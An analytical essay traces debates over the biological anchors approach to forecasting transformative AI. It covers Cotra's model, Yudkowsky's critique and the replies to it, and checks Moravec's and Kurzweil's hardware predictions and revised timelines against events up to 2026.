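In *Biological Anchors*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander tried a quite different set of inputs. He quadrupled the lifetime anchor's weight, removed the genome anchor, cut the spending ceiling to a tenth, lowered economic growth and slowed the fall in hardware prices, but sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065, partly because some of his changes offset others. The date also depends on the logarithm of the compute required, as it did in Kurzweil's forecast, so large changes in the requirement have a limited effect. Before spending reaches its ceiling, the gap between required and affordable compute closes by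 more than 0.4 orders of magnitude a year at the rates used above, so even a hundredfold error in the requirement moves the date by less than five years.

The model's near-term probabilities depend heavily on its inputs. Alongside her best guess, Cotra published an aggressive version with a median of 2040 and a conservative version with a median of 2080. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists the probability of transformative AI by 2036, the year in Karnofsky's original claim, as 45% in the aggressive version, 18% in the best guess and 2% in the conservative version. A funder who wanted to know whether the chance exceeded 10% could get either answer from inputs that Cotra considered defensible.

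In her interview with Filan, Cotra changed several of the model's inputs. If algorithms stopped improving, the probability of transformative AI by 2036 fell from about 20% to 12%, and the probability by 2100 fell to 60%. If developers were already willing to spend $100 billion on a training run instead of $1 billion, the probability within five years rose from 3% to 10%.

In *Draft report on AI timelines*, the post that released her work, Cotra described the numbers as "very much in flux" and said they did not yet represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. She asked readers not to circulate the key graphs on social media. Some people she respected worried that a polished report would attract more investment in AI.

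She also warned that the model counts only computing power. Developers will need suitable data and training environments too, and regulation or a catastrophe could interrupt research. These obstacles would make the model's near-term probabilities too high. Its probabilities for later in the century would probably be too low, because researchers would have had decades to find cheaper routes, such as a group of specialised systems that together transform the economy. She guessed that the two errors roughly cancel around the median.

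Training might also take too long, even if a developer can afford it. At 10^20 FLOP/s, a run of 10^30 FLOP would last about three centuries. A developer can shorten the run by buying more processors and having them work on different examples at the same time, and Cotra cited findings that a model may learn from 100 million examples in 1,000 successive steps. This works well for short examples, but if each example lasts a subjective year, 1,000 successive steps take 1,000 subjective years. To finish within a few years, the model would have to run hundreds of times faster than a person. Cotra had not examined this problem in depth and thought it might delay the later dates.

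### What became of the knowledge objection

Cotra's model includes all three factors that Yudkowsky listed in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. It represents the supply of computing power by the price of compute and the spending on it, and the growth of knowledge by the rate at which better algorithms reduce the compute required. For the third factor, the compute that AGI would need at a given level of knowledge, the model uses a probability distribution over the compute needed for training with 2020 methods.

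Cotra was very uncertain about the third factor, and her distribution for it covers about 22 orders of magnitude. But she showed that a distribution this wide can still give a usable forecast if the supply of compute grows fast enough to cross most of the range within a century. Her model also uses the size of the network and the scaling laws to estimate how much compute the search for a working mind would take, an estimate Moravec's argument had lacked.

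The Uncertain Future had treated knowledge as a separate condition alongside hardware. In Cotra's model, knowledge instead lowers the amount of hardware required, as Yudkowsky had described. However, she treated hardware and algorithmic progress as independent trends, so in her model a halt in chip production would not change the rate of algorithmic progress. The evidence that many ideas work well only on larger computers suggests that this assumption is wrong.

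Sudden discoveries play only a small part in the model. Cotra gave a 10% probability in 2020 that none of the anchors would be enough and let it decline to 3% by 2100, on the assumption that researchers would gradually find whatever was missing. This made little difference before 2050. The weights of the six anchors never change. She acknowledged that a breakthrough might, for example, raise the lifetime anchor's weight from 5% in 2020 to 50% by 2080, but she did not model this, partly because she would have had to invent the numbers and partly because she doubted that breakthroughs mattered much.

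If somebody discovered how to make a machine learn as efficiently as the lifetime anchor assumes, that anchor's median compute requirement would apply. At the rates in the worked example, it would be affordable in about 2028, some sixteen years before the medium-horizon anchor's. Cotra regarded this possibility as a reason her dates might be too late.

Cotra's model assumes that some amount of computation would be enough without new ideas. She told Filan that this amount lies somewhere between the computation of a human lifetime and that of the whole of evolution, and that researchers who received it today could work out within a few years how to train a transformative model. The calculation does not estimate how likely this is. The 10% for "none of these" comes closest, but Cotra chose that number herself, and neither the brain's speed nor the price of chips has any bearing on it.

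No amount of training would make the wrong kind of network transformative. Cotra had better grounds for optimism than Moravec, because by 2020 researchers had methods that kept improving as they added compute. But the scaling laws described how well a model predicts text, and nobody had shown that the same methods would produce a model able to do scientific research. She told Filan that the analysis would not help anyone who rejected the assumption that these methods would be enough. A reader who gives that assumption a probability of 10% must also cap the chance of transformative AI this century at 10%, however cheap computing becomes.

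## 2021–2022: the dispute over whether the old objections still applied

Cotra's model allowed for the cost of training and for better algorithms, both of which Moravec had left out of his dates. Yudkowsky argued that it repeated Moravec's mistake anyway in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, published on 1 December 2021. The essay is a dialogue in which he argues with Moravec, then with someone who in about 2006 had added up the computation of every brain in evolutionary history, and then with a character called OpenPhil, who defends Cotra's report.

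Yudkowsky describes each forecaster as correcting the last by choosing a new biological quantity. Moravec estimated the operations needed to run one brain. Someone in 2006 estimated that evolving the human brain took about 10^43 operations, and Cotra estimated the operations needed to train an artificial network of similar power. Yudkowsky agreed that a corrected argument should be considered anew, but he thought none of these quantities could be used to predict when AGI would arrive.

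He wrote his opponents' lines as well as his own, but left one of OpenPhil's answers blank, with a note that he could not predict it. Karnofsky replied about three weeks later, readers replied in the comments, and the blogger Scott Alexander responded in 2022.

### Watts and operations

Yudkowsky argued that matching the human brain's operations per second is no better a sign that AGI is near than matching its power supply of about 20 watts. Nobody expects AGI to arrive once engineers can supply a computer with that much power, because brains and chips use energy so differently, and he argued that they use computation just as differently. He thought people took the comparison of operations seriously only because they did not know how a brain or a future AGI uses computation.

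Yudkowsky described some differences between brains and chips. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so a brain can take at most about 100 successive steps in half a second. A chip can perform a billion successive steps in a second. A fast serial machine can imitate a slow parallel one by doing its jobs in turn, but the reverse is not always possible, because some steps need the result of the step before. Chips are also precise, while synapses are noisy, so a brain would need many synapses to add two numbers exactly. Yudkowsky concluded that skilled builders could make a human-level mind with fewer operations per second than the brain uses, and thought this too obvious to qualify with "very probably".

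This is a sound argument about what is possible, but the builders of the first AGI may not be that skilled. Deep learning also loses much of the serial advantage, since GPUs get their speed from doing many multiplications at once. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Karnofsky wrote that he would not bet that AGI software in the coming decades would be well over 100 times as efficient as the brain's.

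Karnofsky responded to the comparison with watts by saying he would take a forecast based on power seriously only if it met certain conditions. AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power, and to have shown insect-like abilities when it used about as much power as an insect. Its power use would also have to be just coming within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's, at about the time machines began to succeed at vision and speech. He thought computation met conditions like these but power did not.

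In deep learning, running a trained model on a chip that needs half the power doesn't change its answers, but training a new model with ten times the compute lowers its loss by roughly the amount that Kaplan and colleagues measured. Power matters to AI because computation requires it, and chip designers can change how much computation each watt provides. The analogy therefore doesn't justify treating computation as irrelevant.

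The old objection still applies to a more specific claim that forecasts based on the brain depend on, which is that machines reach human level at some predictable multiple of the brain's computation. The scaling laws give no such multiple, because they describe how performance rises with computation, not where a human would be on the curve. Karnofsky's comparison with insects is weak evidence on this point, since it depends on judging whether a program that plays StarCraft is about as clever as a bee.

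In his review on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander illustrated the problem with an imaginary Victorian scientist who wants to know when people will build ships that travel through space. The scientist notices that the Moon travels through space and takes its diameter as his anchor. The longest ship has grown from 100 metres in 1843 to 200 metres in 1858, a doubling in 15 years, which he cautiously rounds up to 18. Alexander's figure for the Moon is 350 kilometres, about a tenth of the true value, and he allows for an error of that size. Ships must therefore grow 1,750-fold, or by 10.8 doublings, and the first spaceship is due in 2052. (Alexander admits that he adjusted the numbers to land on Cotra's median.)

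The scientist has extrapolated a quantity that is easy to measure and missed the invention of rockets. But larger neural networks have become better at many of the things people do, while longer ships never got any nearer to space. Alexander also noted that computation, unlike length, can replace knowledge. A programmer with enough computation could play perfect Go by searching every possible game, or could rerun evolution. Better methods reduce the computation needed, and Cotra had included a term for that.

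### Whether better methods make the estimate too late

Yudkowsky next argued that Cotra's term for algorithmic progress covered the wrong kind of progress. It allowed for training a network of 300 trillion parameters on ten trillion examples somewhat more efficiently than in 2020, but he expected the builders of AGI to look for whatever route was cheapest and quickest. If AGI came as late as 2040, they would probably use a method that nobody in 2021 knew. He reasoned that knowledge accumulates and is rarely lost, so the cheapest known method can only get cheaper. In 2006 he had dismissed the estimate of 10^43 operations for the same reason. He was sure then that something would replace evolutionary search, though he did not know it would be gradient descent, which adjusts a network's connections step by step to reduce its errors.

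In the worked example for Cotra's medium-horizon anchor, a developer can afford about 10^28 FLOP in 2030, when training still requires about 10^33. To make transformative AI possible by that route in 2030, the discovery this argument needs would have to reduce the training requirement about 100,000-fold, on top of the progress Cotra already assumed. For 2035, the additional reduction would have to be about 1,000-fold.

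The OpenPhil character then raises two objections, and Yudkowsky partly accepts both. The first is that the same reasoning would have misled him in 1988. He would have told Moravec that engineers would find more efficient methods than biology's, so AGI should come before computers matched the brain. Yudkowsky gives this criticism some weight. He had talked that way in his youth, and he still owned a T-shirt spray-painted with "Singularity 2005".

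The other objection concerns the logic of Yudkowsky's claim that Cotra's estimate was both uninformative and predictably too late. If her method of training one very large network would work, AGI should arrive by the time someone can afford it, or sooner if someone finds a cheaper route, so her date is a rough upper limit. If the method would not work at any price, her date sets no limit, and AGI might come earlier or much later. Yudkowsky thought the method probably would not work, so he could not use its cost to argue that her date was too late.

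He conceded that there was "some justice to that" and revised his position. He now held that a biological estimate reveals very little about when AGI will arrive. For unrelated reasons, he also thought Cotra's dates were too late. He declined to give a median year because he thought that naming years did harm, though he acknowledged that his behaviour implied one well before 2050. In the 2025 discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he summarized his reply as "You don't know, I don't know, your premises are clearly false". He added that if anyone insisted on a direction of error, Cotra's timelines were too long.

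This position is more defensible, but it gives little support for the early date. Yudkowsky offered an argument for that date to people who insisted on using biology. He suggested two anchors, the computation used by evolution and that used by a single brain. In 1960, researchers with an unlimited computer might have had to rerun evolution, which would have taken 10^43 operations. By 2021 they had gradient descent, which he estimated would need ten orders of magnitude fewer, and he expected further discoveries to bring the requirement closer to that of one brain. He called this a clever argument for people whose errors he couldn't otherwise correct, and he advised against extrapolating the shift.

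Extrapolating the trend anyway gives a halving about every 22 months (ten orders of magnitude in 61 years), only slightly faster than the halving every two to three years that Cotra assumed. The larger disagreement is over how far the fall can go. Cotra capped it at between 100-fold and 100,000-fold, depending on the anchor, while Yudkowsky described a ten-billionfold fall that had already happened. But removing her cap from the worked example only brings the medium-horizon date forward from 2044 to about 2042, because the cap doesn't take effect until 2040. A much earlier date would require a sudden jump, and the history of the two anchors doesn't show when the next one will happen.

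Karnofsky mainly objected that most of the essay attacked an assumption Cotra had not made. She had written that by the time her route became affordable, somebody would plausibly have developed transformative AI "through that route or any cheaper route". Karnofsky said in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* that he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard of the method but still found it useful.

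A reader can use the bound without believing the whole model. Someone who gives even odds that a large enough network would work, but otherwise accepts Cotra's estimates of 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, should give transformative AI at least a 25% chance by 2052 and nearly 40% by 2100. Every other route to it adds to those figures. This is a strong argument against the common view that such AI is nowhere close and can be ignored, which Karnofsky said was the view he most wanted to correct. As he acknowledged, it doesn't apply to someone who already expects AGI by 2035.

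Yudkowsky and Karnofsky mainly disagreed about whether the route would work. Yudkowsky called the assumption "not only tentative but probably false", while Karnofsky called a slightly modified version of it tentative and probably true. Karnofsky also saw no good reason to expect a new paradigm to dominate by 2040. Deep learning had produced most of the breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and he suspected that earlier fashions had changed more often because they achieved less.

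Alexander found the possibility of new paradigms one of Yudkowsky's two most persuasive points, but he noted that they could delay AGI as well as hasten it. Finding the right idea might take decades, or the next paradigm might need more computation than deep learning, just as deep learning had needed more than its predecessors. Earlier forecasters had mostly expected AI too soon. Yudkowsky was predicting that Cotra's forecast would prove too late, which Alexander thought was the harder case to make.

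### Two guesses that later years could check

Yudkowsky supported his doubts about the route with a guess about scaling the exact design of GPT-3 up to Cotra's brain-sized network. He mostly suspected that its loss would level off not far beyond GPT-3's, so that it would behave "like GPT-4 would, but not much better". GPT-4 did not yet exist, which made the guess hard to pin down. In December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT, he made a similar guess on Twitter: scaling ChatGPT would not by itself produce AGI, and AGI would take "surprisingly long from here". He added that a child conceived that month might have a fair chance of living to see kindergarten. A commenter in the 2025 discussion estimated that such a child would start kindergarten in September 2028.

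OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and reported that it had predicted the model's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, so the curve had not flattened by then. Language models have since gone far beyond GPT-4, but their developers also changed their methods, for example by training models by trial and reward on problems with checkable answers and letting them reason at length before replying. No developer has announced a network of 300 trillion parameters with the unaltered design of 2021, so the literal guess remains untested. It has done badly as a reason to expect the whole approach to stall. Karnofsky's version, that something "not too far off" the GPT design would be a strong contender, has held up better.

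The other guess concerned mixture-of-experts, a technique that divides a network into many smaller ones and uses only a few of them for each piece of input. Yudkowsky said that he did not primarily expect the technique to succeed, and that he would not have drawn attention to it if he had thought it promising. He mentioned it as an easy-to-picture example of how engineers might avoid training an entire brain-sized network at once.

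Mixture-of-experts has become common in large language models. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters and uses about 37 billion of them, or an eighteenth, for each token. Yudkowsky was wrong about the technique, but he correctly predicted that engineers would find ways to avoid running the whole network. The effect on Cotra's calculation depends on the size of the saving. Compared with an equally capable ordinary network, DeepSeek-V3 saves less than 18-fold, because an ordinary network with fewer than 671 billion parameters could match it. Even an 18-fold saving would equal only about eight years of progress at Cotra's faster rate, so a single technique of this kind fits within her term for better algorithms. The total fall in computing requirements measured for language models is harder to fit, since it was much faster than she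 had assumed.

### Fifty times the compute

Yudkowsky had calculated that, at Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress, 2006 methods with about 50 times the compute should reproduce any 2021 result. He added that a network built only with 2017 methods should match GPT-2, from 2019, with about twice the compute, and that a program using 2006 methods should play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. As with the chess programs, these conclusions don't follow from the measured rate, because an old method may never reach a newer standard.

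That answer defends the measured rate but creates a problem for the model. Cotra stated the requirement for transformative AI in terms of 2020 methods. In the comments under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Vanessa Kosoy asked what that figure means if those methods stop improving long before they become transformative. The requirement would then be astronomically large or infinite, and halving it every few years would never bring it within reach.

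Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who largely accepted Cotra's framework, replied that about 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough with the methods of 2020, and that Cotra put the chance at about 50%. Kosoy did not dispute that someone could write down such a number, but she wanted to know why a network the size of a brain should perform like a brain. Kokotajlo agreed that forecasters should not put much weight on brain-sized networks, and thought the framework would still work without them.

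Mark Xu offered one defence, a model in which each new algorithm keeps improving over a wider range of compute than the last. Kosoy applied it to biological anchors. If researchers always find the best practical algorithm soon after the necessary compute becomes available, they should match biology by the time they have as much compute as biology used, and earlier if biology's algorithm was poor. But supercomputers had passed Moravec's figure for the brain in 2008 without producing AGI. The next candidate, the computation of a human lifetime, was only about one order of magnitude above the largest models of 2021, so it would give a very early date, while the computation of evolution would give a late one. Xu's model gave no reason to prefer the estimates in between, which were based on artificial neural networks and to which Cotra had given most of the weight.

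This is a better objection than Yudkowsky's calculation, because someone can accept that compute drives progress and still see no way to derive the amount of compute needed for training from the brain. Jacob Cannell, who thought hardware had already roughly matched the brain, similarly considered most of Cotra's anchors poorly grounded. He thought nearly all the remaining uncertainty was about how quickly researchers would find algorithms that make better use of additional compute.

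Shulman argued that compute deserves the most attention because it has changed the most. He conceded to Kosoy that if compute and labour always rose together, nobody could tell which one mattered more, but he pointed to events that had separated them. In the mid-2000s, for example, chip makers could no longer raise clock speeds each time they shrank their transistors, because the chips would overheat. A few years later, researchers gained access to GPUs for general computing. He also cited data on whether compute or labour better predicted the results of individual papers. He thought this evidence suggested that hardware had contributed more to progress.

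Charlie Steiner, another commenter, warned against inferring from a vast fall in the price of compute that hardware accounted for most of the progress. In chess, each multiplication of computing power by a fixed amount adds roughly the same number of rating points, or fewer, so a vast fall in price can produce a modest gain in play. He added that new software might change the amount of hardware AGI needs by more than 20 orders of magnitude, and might do so unpredictably. Shulman had a good reason for forecasters to model compute most carefully, but that reason does not establish how much of the progress came from compute.

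Alexander said that Shulman's argument and Christiano's comparison of natural and human designs had influenced him most. He decided to give Cotra's report some weight, more than Yudkowsky did. But her median was close to what he already believed from a forecasting site and a survey of experts, so it hardly changed his mind. Yudkowsky had given him only "a black box with 'EARLY' scrawled on it", so he couldn't move towards Yudkowsky's view either.

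### Always thirty years away

Cotra's 2020 report gave a median of about 2050, thirty years away, which Yudkowsky took as a sign that she had adjusted her uncertain inputs until the answer sounded reasonable. The writer Charles Platt had observed that forecasters always put strong AI about thirty years in the future, and Vinge cited him in the 1993 speech that predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Yudkowsky suspected that Vinge had chosen the figure partly as a joke, and preferred Vinge's more careful statement that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Yudkowsky wrote that someone would publish another biological estimate putting AGI thirty years away two years before the end of the world.

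Karnofsky replied that the fit was looser than it looked, since his own median was 40 years and several people he knew had used the same report to arrive at 15 or less. Matthew Barnett, a forecaster, then tested the law on AI Impacts' collection of predictions. A straight line through all of them did not match the law well and implied that a forecast made in 2020 should place AGI more than 30 years away. When he removed every prediction later than 2100, which he admitted was arbitrary, the line matched the law more closely and the median forecast was 25 years. This roughly agrees with the 15 to 25 years that Armstrong and Sotala had found most common.

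Even an exact law would not show whether Cotra's forecast was too early or too late. If AGI arrives in 2035, someone who said "thirty years" in 1990 was 15 years too early, and someone who said it in 2020 was 15 years too late. If it arrives in 2050, the 2020 forecast was exactly right. Karnofsky similarly argued that anyone who expects AGI around the middle of this century should think "a few decades" was a fairly good answer for most of the past few decades, and much better than the usual assumption that AGI would not happen.

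The law does give a reason to suspect that forecasters choose convenient inputs. Alexander suspected this too, because Cotra's estimates of training compute covered 17 orders of magnitude by his count, yet four of her six anchors gave dates within twenty years of 2050, about the same date that surveys and forecasting sites gave. One test is to run the same method with data from an earlier year. A forecaster who always says "thirty years" would have said 2030 in the year 2000, while a method based on steady trends should still have given about 2050. In the dialogue, OpenPhil says that Cotra tried to show this in her report. Yudkowsky replies that anyone can find a trend that fits in hindsight, and that nobody he knows predicted the AI of 2020.

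He also rejected the idea that doubt by itself should move a person towards 2050. A character called Humbali argues that Yudkowsky's early date is the more confident one, so he should allow for being wrong by spreading his probability over more years, which would make his median later. Yudkowsky replies that a median of 50,000 years from now would spread the probability much more widely, but would also imply about a 99% chance of no AGI in the next thousand years, which is not a modest claim. The reply is correct, because ignorance is not a reason to prefer any particular date, and a median thirty years away needs evidence as much as one ten years away.

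### Whether Moravec predicted AGI for 2010

The claim in the essay's title relies on a history of failed forecasts, and the first example is Moravec. Yudkowsky has him announce in 1988 that *Mind Children* projects strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts", because supercomputers would by then perform 10^13 operations per second. That hardware arrived in 2008, but strong AI did not follow. Karnofsky and Alexander both accepted that Moravec had made such a prediction, though Karnofsky gave the date as 2010–2020.

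Several readers looked for the claim and could not find it. In the comments, Christiano traced it to the book's forecast that supercomputers would match the brain's computing power before 2010 and personal computers would do so by 2030. He judged from the surrounding text that Moravec expected the effects of AI between those years, with wide margins. Gwern Branwen pointed out that Moravec, in his 1998 paper, predicted only cheap hardware in the 2020s and did not commit to how long the software would take after that. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have revised a failing forecast in the ten years between the two texts.

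Kokotajlo then went back to the 1988 book. He read its section "Human equivalence in 40 years", that is, in 2028, as a forecast of the computing power in a personal computer. He also found a passage in which Moravec expects robots to work alongside people in half a century. These robots would reason far better than humans and move and perceive about as well.

The charge of misreading is therefore correct. In 1988 Moravec gave 2010 as a date for hardware, and he expected machines to match people between about 2028 and 2038. Ten years earlier he had predicted "truly smart machines by 2010", but he based that date on a comparison between the pace of technology and the pace of evolution. Yudkowsky attached the date from that article to the 1988 hardware calculation. He also invented the line in his dialogue where Moravec says that three orders of magnitude would delay strong AI only until 2020.

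The mistake weakens Yudkowsky's claim that the trick never works. When he wrote in 2021, neither the forecast Moravec made in 1988 nor Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 had come due, so he could not count them as failures. Moravec's dates from the 1970s had failed, but mainly because nobody paid for the machine. The best-documented early failure left in the essay is Yudkowsky's own target of 2005, which he had not derived from biology. His objection to the reasoning does not depend on this record, because Moravec had no way to show that a computer as powerful as a brain would be enough, or how long the software would take, whichever year he named.

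## 2022–2026: how the forecasts turned out and what replaced them

Most of the dates in Moravec's and Kurzweil's hardware forecasts have now passed, so we can check them against real machines. In 1988 Moravec forecast that a $10 million supercomputer would perform 10^13 operations per second before 2010. This happened several years before 2008, the year Yudkowsky gave in a footnote to *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, where he wrote that Moravec "just about nailed this part."

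The TOP500 project ranks the world's fastest supercomputers by how quickly they solve a large set of equations in a test called Linpack, which uses 64-bit numbers. IBM's ASCI White took first place in November 2000 with 4.9 × 10^12 operations per second, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from November 2000 to November 2001*. Its theoretical peak speed, listed as 1.2 × 10^13 in TOP500's *November 2002* (2002), was already above Moravec's figure of 10^13. Japan's Earth Simulator reached 3.6 × 10^13 on Linpack in June 2002. TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 2002 to June 2004* calls the size of that jump unparalleled in the ranking's history. By 2008 the fastest machine ran at 10^15, a hundred times Moravec's figure.

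Both machines cost far more than $10 million, so a better test is the cluster Virginia Tech assembled from 1,100 Apple desktop computers for about $6 million. Moravec reported in 2004 that it had run at more than 10^13 operations per second, so his forecast came true about six years early, at little more than half the price.

### What $1,000 buys

Moravec later forecast that $1,000 would buy 10^14 operations per second in the 2020s. Kurzweil expected the same money to buy 2 × 10^16 by around 2020, or by 2023 in a slightly later calculation. Whether these forecasts came true depends on the number format, because a chip can do more operations per second on shorter, less precise numbers. A 32-bit number carries about seven decimal digits, while a 4-bit number can take only sixteen values.

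Nvidia's GeForce RTX 5080, a graphics card released in January 2025 at a list price of $999, is a reasonable guide to how much computing power $1,000 buys in 2026. These are its peak speeds in Nvidia's specifications.

| Number format | Operations per second | Compared with Moravec's 10^14 | Compared with Kurzweil's 2 × 10^16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 5.6 × 10^13 | about half | 1/360 |
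| 16-bit floating point, adding up in 32 bits | 1.1 × 10^14 | slightly more | 1/180 |
| 4-bit floating point | 9 × 10^14 | nine times | 1/22 |

(Nvidia advertises a figure twice as high as the last one, but it applies only to networks in which half the connections are zero.)

The graphics card needs a computer around it, and programs seldom reach its peak speed. Moravec also counted general-purpose instructions, whereas the card is fast only at doing the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Even so, his forecast was within a factor of about two for the number formats researchers normally use for training.

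Kurzweil's forecast was wrong by a factor of 22 to 360, depending on the number format. At 16 bits the shortfall is about seven and a half doublings, which would take nine years to close at the tenfold gain every four years that AI Impacts measured, or nineteen if prices halve every 2.5 years, as Cotra assumed. His lower forecast from 2005, 10^16 by around 2020, also failed in every format in the table.

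These results show only that Moravec was more careful about prices, not whose estimate of the brain was better. He was wrong about who would pay. He thought human-level machines would make economic sense once they cost $1,000 each, but companies have started buying computers worth billions long before that, because one trained model can serve millions of customers. The Apollo-scale programme he had once imagined would have cost a few billion dollars over ten years. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had spent nearly $10 billion on computing in a single quarter, up from $433 million in all of 2023.

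### Cotra moves her median to 2040

Cotra had built large budgets into her model, but she too came to think her forecast was too late. In 2022 she moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. She raised her probability that it would arrive by 2036 from 15% to 35%, and by 2050 from 50% to 60%.

The main reason was that she now had an easier target. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, because the resulting systems would then develop the AI scientists. For example, if people would need ten years to get from such a system to an AI scientist, and the system made research ten times faster, the work would take one year.

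One reader objected that AI research is often short of computers rather than people. How much this matters depends on the production function that Hanson had asked Moravec for. If research speed grows with the square root of the labour available, ten times the labour makes research only about three times as fast, and the ten years shrink to about three instead of one.

The easier target also made it more plausible that training would take less compute. Cotra had thought a transformative model would need to learn unfamiliar skills quickly, and that teaching it to do so would take examples lasting hours. A model that only writes code and runs AI experiments might not need this ability. She therefore gave substantial weight to a brain-sized network that gets feedback about once a second, as GPT-3 did. The typical delay in her original short-horizon anchor was 32 seconds, so this option needs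 about 32 times less compute.

She also found that a dollar bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had estimated. She expected profits from early AI products to attract more research money than her trend lines allowed for, and noted that models had improved on several tests faster than professional forecasters had predicted.

One finding, however, pushed Cotra's forecast later. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind had shown, with a model called Chinchilla, that developers were making their networks too large and training them on too little text. Correcting this gave better results for the same amount of computation. But Cotra had set the size of her network by comparison with the brain, and a network of that size now seemed to need more data, and so more computation, to train. A reader found it strange that a discovery that made training more efficient should delay her forecast,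 since anybody could still use the old method. Her reasoning makes sense if the brain's size shows how large a mind has to be, and if a network of that size needs the full amount of data to work as well as a brain. If only a model's performance matters, and not its size, the same discovery brings AGI closer.

Other readers noticed that Cotra's probability rose by almost four percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, and then by only one point a year. She explained that spending on AI could grow quickly while it was still small, but that growth would have to slow by the 2040s or 2050s, when developers would be spending tens of billions of dollars on training. Anthropic's computing bill had already reached nearly $40 billion a year by late 2026, although only part of that pays for training. If she was right that growth must slow once spending is that high, it may slow well before 2040.

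Cotra has since shortened her timeline further, to about a 25% chance by 2028 and 50% by 2031 or 2032. These probabilities are roughly five times what her 2020 model implied for those years, but they are for a milestone that is easier to reach than transformative AI.

### Where the twenty years went

In an early 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander revisited Cotra's report and found that most of its assumptions had held up. AI had improved mainly because developers used more compute, the scaling laws had mostly held, and no new method had replaced deep learning. Cotra had also come close on the price of computing and on how fast spending would grow. She had expected a $1 billion training run by 2025. According to a comment under *Takeoff Speeds Update*, Epoch estimated that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, cost $400 million to train.

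But he thought Cotra's date of 2052 was about twenty years too late. AGI did not exist when he wrote, so he was comparing her forecast with newer ones, which ranged from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He had also helped to write the scenario *AI 2027*, one of the best-known forecasts at the early end of that range. Nobody can say yet that 2052 is wrong, but forecasters can now check the inputs to Cotra's model.

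Alexander blamed Cotra's estimate of how fast better algorithms reduce the compute needed for training. Her rate implies a gain of about 30% a year, whereas Epoch estimates 200% a year, or threefold, for language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold a year. Cotra had started from a halving time of 16 months, measured for AlexNet, and lengthened it to two or three years. According to Alexander, later research found that the rate depends heavily on the task, and that AlexNet's task was an easy one where researchers had already made the simplest gains.

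A short calculation shows how much the rate of algorithmic progress matters. Halving the compute required every 2.5 years saves 0.12 orders of magnitude a year, and a threefold yearly gain saves 0.48. The calculation assumes a gap of seven orders of magnitude in 2025, roughly the gap for Cotra's medium-horizon anchor. It keeps her other rates, so falling prices contribute 0.12 orders of magnitude a year and rising spending contributes 0.15.

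| | Cotra's rate | Threefold a year | Threefold a year, with Cotra's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from prices and spending, per year | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Gain from algorithms, per year | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.48 until late 2029, then none |
| Time to close the gap | 18 years | 9 years | 17½ years |
| Date | 2043 | 2034 | 2042–43 |

The corrected rate brings the date forward by nine years, but by only about four months in the last column, which applies Cotra's limit on algorithmic progress. For this anchor, she allowed algorithms to improve at most a thousandfold after 2020, and in the worked example they had used up part of that by 2025. Faster progress then reaches the limit sooner but doesn't raise it. At threefold a year from 2020, algorithms would reach it during 2026. This complicates Alexander's diagnosis, because if the limit was a mistake, it was as important as the mistake in her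 rate.

An error in the brain estimate changes the starting gap by a fixed amount, so forecasters since Kurzweil were right to reassure readers that even a huge one would move the date by only a few years. But the effect of an error in an annual rate grows every year. Projections using Cotra's rate and the threefold rate differ by 0.36 orders of magnitude after one year and 3.6 after ten, which is more than the difference between Moravec's and Kurzweil's estimates of the brain's speed.

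Cotra had published probabilities for her anchors but used single values for her rates. If she had thought rates of 0.12 and 0.48 equally likely, she would have given early dates a much higher probability. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had criticised her for using single values and argued that algorithms would improve faster than she assumed. The blogger Nostalgebraist had argued that her elaborate model depended essentially on the assumption that Moore's law would continue. He was wrong about which input would matter most, but he had also warned readers not to rely on her forecast of algorithmic progress, because she had said she had spent the least time on it.

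Alexander also used recent tests of AI systems to judge Cotra's anchors, but this argument is weaker. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a system's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do the tasks that the system can complete at a given success rate. Because the best models could do tasks that take people hours but were not yet AGI, Alexander concluded that the anchor based on seconds "is ruled out". But Cotra's horizon was the delay before a model gets feedback during training, not the length of the tasks it can do afterwards. Developers train language models mainly to predict the next token, which gives immediate feedback, and these models can now do tasks that take people hours. If anything, this suggests that short-horizon training goes further than Cotra expected, although developers now also train models on longer problems.

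### Whether the answer came first

A commenter under Alexander's post thought social pressure might have settled Cotra's answer in advance, and doubted that one wrong number had spoiled an otherwise sound forecast. If she had used a higher rate of algorithmic progress, he suggested, she might have adjusted something else to get back to a respectable date. His evidence was that she later moved her forecast in the same direction as opinion around her, and had said she did so mostly after thinking and talking to people, not because of events.

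Alexander replied that Cotra had little room to adjust this number, because she had used the only study available, and that the study's rate was too low even before she reduced it. He was only partly right, because her report also mentions Katja Grace's comparison of six fields, which she had chosen not to examine in detail, and because her adjustment changed the result. If she had kept AlexNet's 16-month halving time, algorithms would contribute 0.23 orders of magnitude a year, and the example's gap would close in 2039 instead of 2043. Her own judgment therefore accounts for about four of the nine years, and the lack of better data for the other five.

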